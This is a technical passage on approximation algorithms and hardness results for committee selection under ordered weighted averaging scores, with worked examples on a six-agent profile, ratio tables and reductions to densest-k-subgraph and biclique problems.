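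The greedy algorithm starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds the item that raises the score most, until it has K items. Skowron and colleagues take its guarantee from a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, which has a short proof. Let OPT be the best possible score and S the score of the committee so far. Adding every member of the best committee would raise the score to at least OPT. By submodularity, the gains from adding these K items separately sum to at least OPT − S, so at least one of them adds (OPT − S)/K or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least 1/K of the gap between S and OPT. After K steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/K)^K times OPT, which is less than OPT/e, so the committee's score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, times OPT.

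The table shows the gains for the six-agent profile with ℓ = 2 and three places to fill.

| Committee so far | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 23 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| a1 | – | 15 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| a1, a2 | – | – | 6 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| a1, a3 | – | 6 | – | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The first two rows agree because an agent's first two items count in full. After a1, items a2 and a3 tie, and choosing either leads to a6 next. Choosing a2 gives the optimal committee {a1, a2, a6}, with 49 points, while choosing a3 gives 45, because the three agents who share a ranking now have their third choice in second position. That is still 92 per cent of the optimum, compared with the 70 per cent that the proof guarantees for three places.

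With approval utilities and harmonic weights, the greedy algorithm is Sequential Proportional Approval Voting. The Danish astronomer and mathematician Thorvald Thiele devised this rule in the 1890s, and Sweden used it briefly in the early 1900s. When each of the six agents approves her top three items, the rule picks a1, a2 and a4 in turn, the same committee that PAV selects.

Building a committee by deletion has no comparable guarantee. *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule* (2026) analyses a rule that starts with all candidates and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the PAV score least. Suppose there is one place to fill and 1,000 voters form 100 groups of ten. All 1,000 approve candidate *a*, and each group also approves nine candidates of its own. Each of those 900 candidates has another 100 supporters who approve nobody else. Every voter in the groups starts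 with ten approved candidates, so removing *a* lowers the score by 1,000 × 1/10 = 100, while removing any other candidate lowers it by 10 × 1/10 + 100 = 101. The rule therefore deletes *a* first and elects somebody with 110 approvals, whereas the greedy algorithm would immediately elect *a*, who has 1,000. If the voters in the groups approve *b* candidates each, examples of this kind push the approximation ratio down towards 1/*b*.

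### Why 63 per cent is the limit for one item

With approval utilities and ℓ = 1, the task is to choose K items so that as many agents as possible approve at least one. This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio better than 1 − 1/e for it. The greedy algorithm therefore has the best possible worst-case ratio for the Chamberlin–Courant rule on approval ballots.

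The main component of Feige's proof is an election in which coordinated choices do much better than uncoordinated ones. Suppose there is one voter for every ten-digit string, and one candidate for each combination of a position and a digit, such as "the third digit is 7". Each voter approves the ten candidates that describe her string. If the committee consists of the ten candidates for the third position, every voter approves exactly one member. If it instead has one candidate for each position, each member is approved by one-tenth of the voters, independently of the others, so 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of the voters approve no member. As the number of possible digits and the number of seats grow together, this share approaches 1/e.

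In a single election of this kind, it is easy to see which candidates belong together. Feige's proof links many copies of the election so that each candidate appears in several of them, and coordinating the choices across all copies means solving an NP-hard labelling problem. An algorithm that guaranteed an approximation ratio above 1 − 1/e could distinguish elections where full coordination is possible from those where almost none is.

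### Counting more items per agent

As ℓ rises, the best achievable ratio improves, but the greedy algorithm's ratio doesn't. Barman and colleagues show this by duplicating items. In an example with four agents and three items, agents 1 and 2 approve a, agents 3 and 4 approve b, and agents 2 and 3 approve c. With two places and ℓ = 1, the committee {a, b} scores 4. All three items tie at the start, so the greedy algorithm may take c first, and it then finishes with 3.

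Now suppose that ℓ = 2, each item has two copies, and the committee has four places. The best committee has both copies of a and b and scores 8. After the greedy algorithm takes one copy of c, no agent has two approved items yet, so the other copy still adds 2 points and the algorithm can take it. Agents 2 and 3 then each have two approved items, so the last two places add only 1 point each. The total is 6, again three-quarters of the optimum. The same duplication turns any bad example for ℓ = 1 into an equally bad one for a larger ℓ, including examples with a ratio close to 1 − 1/e.

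Barman and colleagues get a better ratio by using linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints in polynomial time. A solution to their program can include fractions of items, as long as the fractions add up to K. If the fractions of the items that an agent approves add up to y, she contributes min(ℓ, y) to the score. Every real committee is a permitted solution, so the program's optimum is at least as high as the best committee's score.

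The second step, pipage rounding, turns the fractions into a committee. It repeatedly picks two items whose fractions are strictly between 0 and 1 and shifts weight from one to the other until one fraction reaches 0 or 1. To choose the direction of each shift, it uses the expected score of a committee that includes each item independently, with probability equal to its fraction. Because the score is submodular, this expected score is a convex function of the amount shifted, so shifting in at least one of the two directions doesn't lower it.

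For example, suppose two of four films are to be chosen, ℓ = 1, and each of six agents approves a different pair of films. The linear program can assign 1/2 to each film, which gives every agent a full point and a total of 6. If each film is included independently with probability 1/2, an agent has an approved film with probability 3/4, so the expected score is 4.5. Shifting the first two fractions to 1 and 0 raises the expected score to 4.75. Doing the same with the other two gives a committee that scores 5, the best possible.

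How much the rounding can lose depends on chance fluctuations. In the worst case, an agent approves many items with tiny fractions that add up to ℓ. The number of approved items on a random committee then has nearly a Poisson distribution with mean ℓ. When it falls below ℓ the agent loses points, and when it exceeds ℓ she gains nothing to make up for them. Her expected score is the following share of ℓ:

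r(ℓ) = 1 − ℓ^ℓ·e^(−ℓ)/ℓ!

The approximation ratio is about 0.63, 0.73, 0.78 and 0.80 for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For large ℓ it is close to 1 − 1/√(2πℓ), because the fluctuations grow only like the square root of ℓ. It reaches 0.96 at ℓ = 100.

For each fixed ℓ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. Barman and colleagues first proved this limit assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the hardness of a particular labelling problem. They generalised Feige's election so that a coordinated committee gives every voter exactly ℓ approved members, while an uncoordinated one gives each voter a nearly Poisson-distributed number. *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems* (Barman, Fawzi and Fermé, 2020) removed the need for the conjecture.

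The linear program can also handle some restrictions on the committee, such as a maximum number of films from each genre, without lowering the approximation ratio. If items have different costs and the group has a fixed budget, a version of the greedy algorithm still guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/e.

### From approvals to arbitrary utilities

The layer formula splits an ℓ-best score into one approval score per level of utility, so these ratios also hold for any utilities. If the utilities are large, one ballot per unit would be too many, but levels with the same approved items can share one ballot that counts once for each level. An agent with utilities 5, 4 and 1 needs three ballots instead of five. One approves all three items and counts once, one approves the best two and counts three times, and one approves only the best and counts once. No agent needs more than m ballots, so the election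 stays small enough for the linear program.

Barman and colleagues prove this extension directly, but the inequality in their lemma omits the utilities from its right-hand side. As printed, it would fail if we divided all utilities by a large enough number, since only the left-hand side would shrink. Their proof establishes the correct version, in which each fraction on the right is multiplied by the agent's utility for the item.

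### Harmonic and other weights

For approval utilities and general nonincreasing weights, let f(t) = α1 + ... + αt be the score from an agent who approves t committee members. The same linear program and rounding reach the ratio

min over x = 1, 2, 3, ... of E[f(N)] / f(x), where N has a Poisson distribution with mean x.

Barman, Fawzi and Fermé prove that if f(t)/t tends to 0 as t grows, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat this ratio unless P = NP. Dudycz, Manurangsi and colleagues had proved the same limit in *Tight Approximation for Proportional Approval Voting* for weights that tend to 0 and drop by a smaller and smaller factor from one position to the next. Harmonic weights, which fall by factors of 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, are one example. The worst case for such weights is x = 1.

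For PAV, this means an election where the ideal committee gives every voter exactly one approved member and 1 point. In the committee that the algorithm finds, about 37 per cent of voters may have no approved member, 37 per cent one, 18 per cent two, and 6 per cent three. A voter's second approved member adds 1/2 point, the third adds 1/3, and so on. These extra points make up for part of the loss, and the average is 0.797 points. The table compares this with other weights.

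| Weights | Best possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 1, then zeros | 0.632 |
| 1, 1, then zeros | 0.729 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... (PAV) | 0.797 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, then zeros | 0.791 |
| 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, ... | 0.739 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 0.708 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.81, ... | 0.952 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.6561, then zeros | 0.847 |

The last two rows fit the library example when each journal is on the shelf only a tenth of the time. The library can guarantee 95 per cent of the optimum if readers will try any number of journals, but only 85 per cent if they give up after five. Cutting off the harmonic weights after three positions makes much less difference, because in the worst case few voters have more than three approved members.

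For PAV, the greedy algorithm is slightly worse than linear programming. Dudycz and colleagues construct elections in which its ratio is at most

(1 − e^(−(1−p))) / (1 − p),

where p is the second weight and the first is 1. For p = 1/2 this is 0.787, so greedy PAV guarantees somewhere between 0.632 and 0.787. The authors leave its exact ratio open, and note that its speed may still make it preferable in practice.

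They also ask whether an approximation ratio above 1 − 1/e is possible for OWA-Winner with arbitrary utilities. The layer formula shows that it is, because Barman, Fawzi and Fermé's algorithm allows a ballot to count several times. Harmonic Borda therefore has a polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of at least 0.797.

The guarantees improve further if the last weight is still a substantial share of the first. If that share is 1 − c, older results on submodular functions give the greedy algorithm a ratio of (1 − e^(−c))/c and a more elaborate algorithm a ratio of about 1 − c/e. For weights that fall from 1 to 1/2, these ratios are 0.787 and 0.816. Barman, Fawzi and Fermé leave open whether 1 − c/e is the limit when the first item counts fully and all others count 1 − c.

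A ratio of 0.797 is a weak guarantee when an almost perfect committee exists. Lackner and Skowron cite an algorithm for PAV that instead keeps the loss to at most 2.36 times the smallest possible. The loss is the number of points by which a committee's score falls short of what it would be if every voter approved K of its members. If the best committee reaches 99 per cent of the maximum, this guarantees 97.6 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from the utility ratio. If the best committee reaches only half of the maximum, the limit on the loss guarantees nothing. No polynomial-time algorithm can give such a guarantee for the Chamberlin–Courant rule on approval ballots unless P = NP, because it would have to find a committee with no loss whenever one exists, which is NP-hard.

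### When many items count

If the weights are nearly equal, a group can simply ignore the differences. Skowron and colleagues prove that the equal-weights winner, which is easy to find, achieves at least a share

(α1 + ... + αK) / (K·α1)

of the best score under any nonincreasing weights. To see why, let P be the winner's total utility with every item counted once, which is the highest such total of any committee. No committee can score more than α1·P, since no weight exceeds α1. The winner itself scores at least P times the average weight, because the larger weights go to the items with the larger utilities. Dividing the two gives the ratio.

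For ℓ-best truncation, the approximation ratio is ℓ/K. In the six-agent profile with ℓ = 2, the K-Borda committee is therefore guaranteed at least two-thirds of the optimum, and it reaches 44 of 49 points. If the number of ignored items, K − ℓ, grows more slowly than K, the ratio tends to 1, which gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). For a tolerance of 1 per cent under (K−1)-best weights, the algorithm uses equal weights if K is at least 100 and tries every committee if K is smaller. Trying every committee takes polynomial time only in a formal sense, because the number of steps can grow like m to the power 99.

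Linear programming gives a PTAS in many more cases. Its approximation ratio r(ℓ) tends to 1 as ℓ, the number of items counted for each agent, grows, so it gives a PTAS whenever ℓ increases without limit with committee size. This covers K/2-best truncation, which counts each agent's preferred half of the committee. For a committee of 100 items, the ratio for this truncation is 0.94 with linear programming and 0.5 with equal weights. At that size, equal weights give the better guarantee only if each agent ignores at most four of the items.

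Arithmetic weights K, K − 1, ..., 1 also have a PTAS. They are the sum of the ℓ-best weights for all ℓ from 1 to K, and for each ℓ the rounding keeps at least a share r(ℓ) of the fractional score. Larger values of ℓ have better ratios and contribute at least as much to the total as smaller ones, so the overall ratio is no worse than the average of r(1), ..., r(K). This average is about 0.93 for K = 100 and tends to 1 as K grows. Adding the same constant to every weight adds a multiple of the K-best score, and the rounding preserves nearly all of that score when K is large.

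Skowron and colleagues had asked for a PTAS for both families with Borda utilities. The argument here works for all utilities, including approvals.

### Agents who are easy to please

The hard approval elections contain agents who value a few items highly and the rest not at all. With Borda utilities, an agent who misses her first choice can still get something almost as good. To capture this property, Skowron and colleagues call utilities (β, γ)-non-finicky if every agent values at least γm items at β·u_max or more, where u_max is the highest utility that any agent gives to any item.

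With six items, Borda utilities are (0.6, 0.5)-non-finicky, because each agent gives three of the six items at least 3 out of 5 points. In general, Borda utilities are (β, 1 − β)-non-finicky, up to rounding, for every β between 0 and 1. Approval utilities are (1, γ)-non-finicky if every agent approves at least a share γ of the items.

Skowron and colleagues give an algorithm for nonincreasing weights that are zero after position ℓ. Each agent starts with ℓ free slots, and an item is acceptable to an agent if it is among her top γm. At each step, the algorithm adds the item acceptable to the most agents who still have a free slot, and the item fills one slot for each of those agents.

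On the six-agent profile with ℓ = 2, let each agent's top three items be acceptable to that agent. Item a1 is acceptable to five agents and is picked first. Item a2 is acceptable to four and is picked second. Both slots are then full for the three agents who share a ranking. The other three agents have one free slot each, and a4 is acceptable to all of them, so it is picked third. The resulting set {a1, a2, a4} scores 48, one point below the optimum.

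The guarantee follows from counting free slots. An agent with s free slots has γm − ℓ + s acceptable items that are not yet on the committee. Adding these numbers up shows that some item fills at least a share γ/ℓ of all the free slots. After K steps, a share of at most e^(−γK/ℓ) remains free. Every filled slot holds an item worth at least β·u_max, and the slots with the largest weights fill first, so the approximation ratio is at least

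β(1 − e^(−γK/ℓ)).

For Borda utilities, the algorithm can choose how many items to treat as acceptable. A shorter list ensures higher utility for each filled slot but leaves more slots empty. The best length gives an approximation ratio of at least 1 − 2W(y)/y, where y = K/ℓ and W(y), the number w that solves w·e^w = y, grows about as slowly as a logarithm. With K = 100, this bound is 0.93 for ℓ = 1 but only 0.65 for ℓ = 10. For fixed ℓ, it tends to 1 as K grows, so using exhaustive search for small committees again gives a PTAS.

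The same method works for geometric weights, because nearly all the weight is on the top positions. If each weight is p times the next, the first ℓ positions hold more than a share 1 − p^(−ℓ) of the total. To come within ε of the optimum, Skowron and colleagues keep about log_p(2/ε) positions, regardless of K, and set the other weights to zero. This loses at most ε/2, and the algorithm for the truncated weights may lose another ε/2. When ε is 2 per cent, seven positions are enough if the weights halve at each step, and three are enough in the library example with journals available 80 per cent of the time.

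Harmonic weights fall too slowly for this. In a committee of 100, the first seven positions have only half the total weight, and their share tends to 0 as the committee grows. Skowron and colleagues therefore left the case of harmonic weights open as well.

### Choosing the committee by lot

With Borda utilities, a random committee is surprisingly good. If the group draws K of the m items by lot, an agent's i-th best item on the committee is on average at position i(m + 1)/(K + 1) in her ranking. Under ℓ-best truncation, the expected score is therefore at least a share

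1 − (ℓ + 1)/(2(K + 1))

of the optimum. With 100 places, this is 0.99 for ℓ = 1 and 0.95 for ℓ = 10, well above the guarantees of the free-slots algorithm. An algorithm can match the average without any randomness by choosing the members one at a time, each time taking the item that gives the highest expected score if lots decide the remaining places.

These numbers reflect Borda utilities more than the quality of random committees. If the airline draws 100 of 1,000 films by lot, a passenger's favourite on board is on average about tenth in her ranking, which is worth 990 of 999 points. A committee with a ratio of 0.99 may therefore have been chosen without regard to the passengers' preferences. In the six-agent profile with ℓ = 2, where random selection does less well because the committee is small, a random committee averages 40.5 points, compared with 45 for the greedy algorithm when it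 breaks the tie unfavourably.

For harmonic weights, a random committee reaches on average at least

1 − 1/H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K.

Because H grows without limit, this is a PTAS for Harmonic Borda, though an extremely slow one. The guarantee is 81 per cent for a committee with 100 places and reaches 90 per cent only at about 12,000. For committees of ordinary size, the guarantee is hardly better than the 79.7 per cent from linear programming.

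Lots work well when few items count, and linear programming works well when many do. Combining them gives a PTAS for Borda utilities with any family of nonincreasing weights. Solve the linear program, reduce all its fractions by a small share δ, and spread the freed δK places evenly over all items before rounding. Then split the weights into ℓ-best scores:

- For ℓ above √K, the rounding preserves almost all of the fractional score, apart from the share δ.
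- For ℓ below √K, the evenly spread places are enough. They put on average δK/100 items from the top 1 per cent of each agent's ranking on the committee, which is far more than √K once K is large.

The same argument works with any small percentage in place of 1 percent, so the total loss can be made as small as one likes. The argument requires a minimum committee size that depends on the tolerance but not on the weights, and exhaustive search handles smaller committees.

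## Weights that ignore the favourite item

Using nonincreasing weights means assuming that an agent makes at least as much use of a better-liked item as of a worse one. This can fail when somebody else decides what she gets. If a senior colleague always has a reader's favourite journal on loan, the reader uses her second favourite, and her weights are (0, 1, 0, ..., 0). The assumption also fails for a passenger who fears that her family will choose the film she likes least and so counts only that film, with weights (0, ..., 0, 1). It fails with Hurwicz weights too, which count only the best and worst items.

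The argument behind the greedy algorithm fails for all these weights. When the favourite item has zero weight, there is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum for arbitrary utilities.

### When diminishing returns fail

Suppose an agent values items a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 2 and 1, and only her second-best item in the committee counts. Skowron and colleagues compare the effect of adding a to two committees. In {c, d}, her second-best item is d. Adding a makes it c, which raises her score by 1, from 1 to 2. In {b, c, d}, her second-best item is c. Adding a makes it b, which raises her score by 7, from 2 to 9.

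If the score were submodular, adding a would never raise it more for the larger committee than for the smaller one. Here a doesn't count in either committee. Adding it only moves another item down into the position that does count, and that item is better in the larger committee. The same happens with approval ballots. If the agent approves only a and b, adding a to {c, d} leaves the score unchanged, while adding it to {b, c, d} raises the score by 1 point.

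The proof of the greedy guarantee relies on the fact that if adding several items together would raise the score, adding at least one of them alone would give at least an equal share of the increase. This fails under the weights (0, 1, 0, ..., 0), which count only each agent's second-best item in the committee, because two items can raise the score together even if neither does so alone. No single item adds anything to an empty committee, so the greedy algorithm has no basis for its first choice.

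For example, suppose an airline must choose ten films. Each of 45 passengers approves a different pair from the same ten films, and five more passengers each approve a private pair that nobody else approves. Choosing the ten shared films scores 45 points. The greedy algorithm may start with a film from a private pair, since every film adds 0. The other film in that pair then adds 1 while every other film adds 0, so the algorithm picks it next. For the third choice, every remaining film adds 0 again. If the algorithm breaks each such tie in favour of a private film, it fills all ten places with private pairs and scores only 5 points.

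### From committees to dense networks

The densest-K-subgraph problem is to find K vertices of a network with as many edges as possible between them. Skowron and colleagues turn it into an election as in the NearlyBloc construction above, but without the extra candidates, so each edge is an agent who approves only its two endpoints. Under (0, 1, 0, ..., 0), a committee's score is again the number of edges between its members.

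No agent approves more than two items, so the weights after the second never matter, and the construction works for every vector that begins with 0, 1. If the first nonzero weight is in a later position ℓ, we add ℓ − 2 items that everyone approves and the same number of seats. A committee must contain all of these items to score above zero, and the approximation ratio stays the same.

In the cube example from the hardness proofs, these weights reverse the comparison between two committees of four. Harmonic weights gave 12 points to four alternate corners and 10 to the corners of one face. Under (0, 1, 0, 0), the alternate corners score 0 and the face scores 4.

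An algorithm with a constant ratio for any of these weights would thus give one for densest-K-subgraph. Skowron and colleagues thought this unlikely, but much of the evidence has changed since they wrote. The best known algorithm has changed little, if at all. The one they cite, by Bhaskara and colleagues, guarantees a share of the optimum close to 1/m^(1/4) in a network of m vertices, which is about a tenth for 10,000 vertices. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (Jones, Potechin and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that this guarantee is hard to improve. It shows that, for K up to √m, the sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of convex programs, fails on random networks throughout the range where an existing theory predicts that the problem is hard.

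Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi pointed out in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (May 2026) that nobody had shown even a 99.9 per cent approximation of densest-K-subgraph to be NP-hard. The known hardness results need assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. One is the Planted Clique Hypothesis, which states that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random network from one in which somebody has hidden a large group of mutually linked vertices. Another concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. This Random 3-SAT Hypothesis states that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a good share of random formulas as unsatisfiable without ever making a mistake. Either hypothesis rules out every constant approximation ratio for densest-K-subgraph.

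Raghavendra and Steurer ruled out constant approximation ratios under a version of the Unique Games Conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) contains a proof of the original conjecture, but that isn't enough for their result. *Hardness of Approximation of (Multi-)LCS over Small Alphabet* (2020) explains that they also need the networks in the conjecture to have a property called small-set expansion.

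The other assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is false. It states that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^o(v), where the exponent grows more slowly than v. In October 2026 OpenAI found such an algorithm, and so did Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Manurangsi had used ETH to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of m^(−1/(log log m)^c) for densest-K-subgraph, for some constant c > 0. Because ETH is false, that argument no longer establishes the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

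A slightly weaker bound still holds under a weaker assumption. Manurangsi (2016), in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, assumes only that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(v^(1−γ)) for any γ > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to v·log log v/√(log v). This is smaller than v by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of v, so the algorithm does not contradict the weaker assumption. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of 1/2^((log m)^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0, and this share tends to 0 as m grows. The bound holds even if the network contains K vertices that are all linked to one another.

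### Counting only the worst item

With approval ballots and the weights (0, ..., 0, 1), a committee scores one point for each agent who approves all K members. The best committee is easy to find when each agent approves exactly K items, as under the Perfectionist rule, but the number of committees to check grows quickly as ballots get longer.

Suppose each agent in the six-agent profile approves her top four items. The best committee of three is {a2, a3, a5}, which four agents approve in full. Item a1 has five approvals but is left out, because no more than three agents approve in full any committee of three that contains it.

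Skowron and colleagues show that this problem is hard in general by a reduction from the maximum edge biclique problem. The input to that problem is a network with two sides, where every edge runs from one side to the other. A biclique consists of some vertices from each side, with every possible edge between them, and the aim is to find one with as many edges as possible. In the reduction, one side becomes the agents and the other the items, and an edge means that the agent approves the item. A committee and its full supporters then form a biclique with K edges per supporter. In the example above, {a2, a3, a5} and its four full supporters give 3 × 4 = 12 edges.

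The biclique problem doesn't fix the committee size K, so the reduction runs the committee algorithm for every possible K and keeps the biclique with the most edges. In the example, sizes 1 to 4 give 6, 10, 12 and 12 edges. If the committee algorithm guarantees some share of the optimum for every K, this biclique has at least that share of the maximum number of edges.

Skowron and colleagues take their hardness result from Feige and Kogan. For a network with n vertices and some constant c, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of 2^(c√(log n))/n unless 3-SAT can be solved in time 2^(v^(3/4+ε)). OpenAI's algorithm is much slower than that, so the assumption that 3-SAT cannot be solved this fast also still stands.

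*Inapproximability of Maximum Biclique Problems, Minimum k-Cut and Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2017) proves a newer bound under different assumptions. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of 1/n^(1−ε) for any constant ε > 0 if randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP and the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis states, roughly, that it is NP-hard to tell a network with a small, almost isolated group of vertices from one in which nearly all edges from any small group lead outside it.

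This leaves almost no room for improvement, since 1/n of the optimum is trivial to reach. With n agents, we can form a committee from each agent's top K items and choose the best of these n committees. An agent's top K items give her the highest minimum she can get, and at least one agent's highest minimum is 1/n of the optimum or more.

### A zero at the end or at the beginning

The weights (1, ..., 1, 0) and (0, 1, ..., 1) each ignore one item per agent, and finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for both. The problem with the first vector has a PTAS, as shown in the previous section, but a constant-factor approximation algorithm for the second would give one for densest-K-subgraph.

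Ignoring an agent's favourite item can remove more of her total value than ignoring her least-liked item. The least-liked of her K items accounts for at most 1/K of their total value, so ignoring it matters little in a large committee. Her favourite may account for all of that value, so a committee with the highest total can score zero under the weights (0, 1, ..., 1).

This happens on the cube when the committee has four places. Every committee has 12 approvals in total. Under (1, 1, 1, 0) every committee scores 12, because no agent approves more than two corners. Under (0, 1, 1, 1) a committee scores 12 minus the number of agents who approve at least one of its corners. All 12 agents approve at least one of the alternate corners, so that committee scores 12 − 12 = 0. Only eight agents approve a corner of the face, so it scores 12 − 8 = 4.

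The score under (0, 1, ..., 1) is the K-best score minus the 1-best score. The K-best score adds up the items' values, and the 1-best score has diminishing returns, so their difference has increasing returns. Approximating both scores well doesn't ensure a good approximation of their difference, because a small error in each can be larger than the difference itself.

A small positive first weight is enough to restore a constant guarantee. Under the weights (0.1, 1, ..., 1), any committee scores between a tenth of its total and its full total, so the committee with the highest total reaches at least 10 per cent of the optimum. This guarantee shrinks to nothing as the first weight falls to 0.

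### Hurwicz weights

Hurwicz weights rise again in the last position, but they also put weight λ on the favourite. Skowron and colleagues use this to reduce the problem to the Chamberlin–Courant case, ℓ = 1. An agent's Hurwicz score is at most her utility for her favourite committee member and at least λ times that utility. An algorithm that achieves a fraction β of the optimal 1-best score therefore achieves at least λβ of the optimal Hurwicz score. The greedy algorithm guarantees a ratio of λ(1 − 1/e) for arbitrary utilities, and with Borda utilities the PTAS for Chamberlin–Courant gives a ratio arbitrarily close to λ. For λ = 0.6, the two ratios are about 0.38 and 0.6.

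The algorithm does not count anyone's worst item. Suppose 100 passengers all approve the same ten films, and the airline has ten places. One of these films gives everyone a favourite, so a perfect algorithm for ℓ = 1 may fill the other nine places with films nobody likes. With λ = 0.6, this committee scores 60, while the ten popular films score 100.

Skowron and colleagues acknowledge that their result has "a bitter-sweet taste", because it amounts to using the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which would not satisfy a group with an important reason for choosing Hurwicz weights. They add that for large λ the result may suggest that such a reason is unlikely to exist. This seems fair for λ = 0.95, where ignoring the worst item loses at most 5 per cent, but for λ = 0.3 the algorithm ignores the item that carries most of the weight.

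The proof that exact Hurwicz winners are NP-hard to find on approval ballots also shows why a constant approximation ratio is such a weak guarantee. The proof adds one seat and one item that everyone approves to a biclique election. Every agent now has a favourite worth 1, so a committee with this item scores λn, plus 1 − λ for each agent who approves all the other members. Finding the best committee still requires finding the best K items under the minimum. But any committee that contains the new item scores at least λ times the optimum, whatever the other members are.

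### What Borda utilities rescue

In the densest-subgraph elections, each agent cares about very few items. This cannot happen with Borda utilities, for which Skowron and colleagues obtain a PTAS when the weights count only an agent's ℓ-th best item, for any fixed ℓ. Their free-slots algorithm from the previous section is not enough, because it may leave many agents with one good item when they need two. The new algorithm fills one position at a time.

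Take ℓ = 2, with 100 places and 1,000 films. The algorithm first chooses 50 films so that at least 97.6 per cent of the agents have one of them in their top 75. It then chooses another 50 so that at least 97.6 per cent of those agents also have one in positions 76 to 150. Because the two blocks of positions don't overlap, the two films must be different. At least 95 per cent of the agents then have a second-best film in their top 150, which guarantees about 81 per cent of the optimum. In general, the ratio for (β, γ)-non-finicky utilities is

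β(1 − ℓ·exp(−γK/ℓ²)).

With approval ballots, the problem also has a PTAS for fixed ℓ if every agent approves at least a constant share of the items. If everyone approves a fifth of the films, the formula gives 98.7 per cent for ℓ = 2 and 100 places.

With Borda utilities, choosing the committee at random gives an even better bound. By the same averaging argument as for ℓ-best truncation, the expected score is at least 1 − ℓ/(K + 1) times the optimum. For ℓ = 2 and K = 100 places, this is 98 per cent. Random selection does worse when the committee is small. In the six-agent profile with three places and ℓ = 2, a random committee scores 15 points on average, compared with 21 for the best committee.

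The optimum for the weights (0, 1, ..., 1) also becomes easy to approximate. An agent's favourite is worth at most m − 1 points, while the K-Borda committee gives agents an average of at least K(m − 1)/2 points each. Ignoring the favourites removes at most 2/K of that committee's total, so the committee reaches at least 1 − 2/K of the optimum.

The bound for random committees weakens as ℓ approaches K. It is about one half for the median and 1/(K + 1) for the minimum. Skowron and colleagues left open how well a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum with Borda utilities.

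## Exact algorithms for few agents and for structured preferences

The hardness results so far allow any number of agents with any combination of preferences. If there are few agents, or if their preferences follow a simple pattern such as a left–right scale, an algorithm can often find the best committee exactly. Otherwise, the agents can still use a general-purpose solver.

### An integer program for any weights

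An integer program is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. Solving one is NP-hard in general, though commercial solvers cope with many large cases. Skowron and colleagues write OWA-Winner in this form with two kinds of variable. The variable y(a) is 1 if the group chooses item a and 0 otherwise, and z(i, a, k) is 1 if a is agent i's k-th best item on the committee. The program maximises

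Σ αk·u(i, a)·z(i, a, k), summed over all agents i, items a and positions k,

under five conditions:

1. Exactly K items have y(a) = 1.
2. Only chosen items can hold a position in an agent's order.
3. Each agent has exactly one item in each position.
4. No item holds two positions for the same agent.
5. Each agent values the item in position k at least as much as the item in position k + 1.

The fifth condition sorts the items and is necessary only if the weights rise somewhere. If an agent's order has a better item below a worse one, swapping the two changes her score by the difference in utility times the difference in weight. Under nonincreasing weights this change is never negative, so maximising the score already produces a correct order. If the weights rise, misplacing items can increase the score. In the six-agent profile, the lone agent values the members of {a1, a2, a6} at 0, 3 and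 1. Under the weights (0, 1, 0) she should contribute 1 point, but without the fifth condition the program would put a2 in second position and count 3.

With 100 agents, 100 items and ten places, the program has 100,100 variables.

### Guessing the order of the seats

For small groups of agents, Bredereck and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any utilities and any nonincreasing weights. It numbers the K seats and tries every combination of ways the agents could rank the seats once they are filled. Each combination fixes the weight that each agent attaches to each seat, so the algorithm can calculate what any item would contribute in any seat. It then assigns a different item to each seat to maximize the total contribution. This is the maximum-weight matching problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

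In the six-agent profile with three seats and the weights (2, 1, 0), agents with the same ranking can share a guess. One possible guess is that the three agents who share a ranking order the seats 1, 2, 3, the pair order them 3, 1, 2, and the lone agent orders them 2, 3, 1. Item a1 in seat 1 then contributes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 points from the three agents, 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 from the pair and nothing from the lone agent.

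| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 | **38** | 24 | 22 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| Seat 2 | 15 | **18** | 13 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Seat 3 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 16 | 9 | **21** |

The best matching puts a1, a2 and a6 in seats 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 77, which is the optimum found earlier. When weights are nonincreasing, a wrong guess about an agent's order cannot overstate that agent's score, so the highest total over all guesses is the true optimum.

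Each agent can order the K seats in K! ways. Since the numbering of the seats is arbitrary, the algorithm can fix one agent's order, which leaves 14,400 guesses for three agents and five seats. The number of items affects only the matching step, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents n and the number of seats K together.

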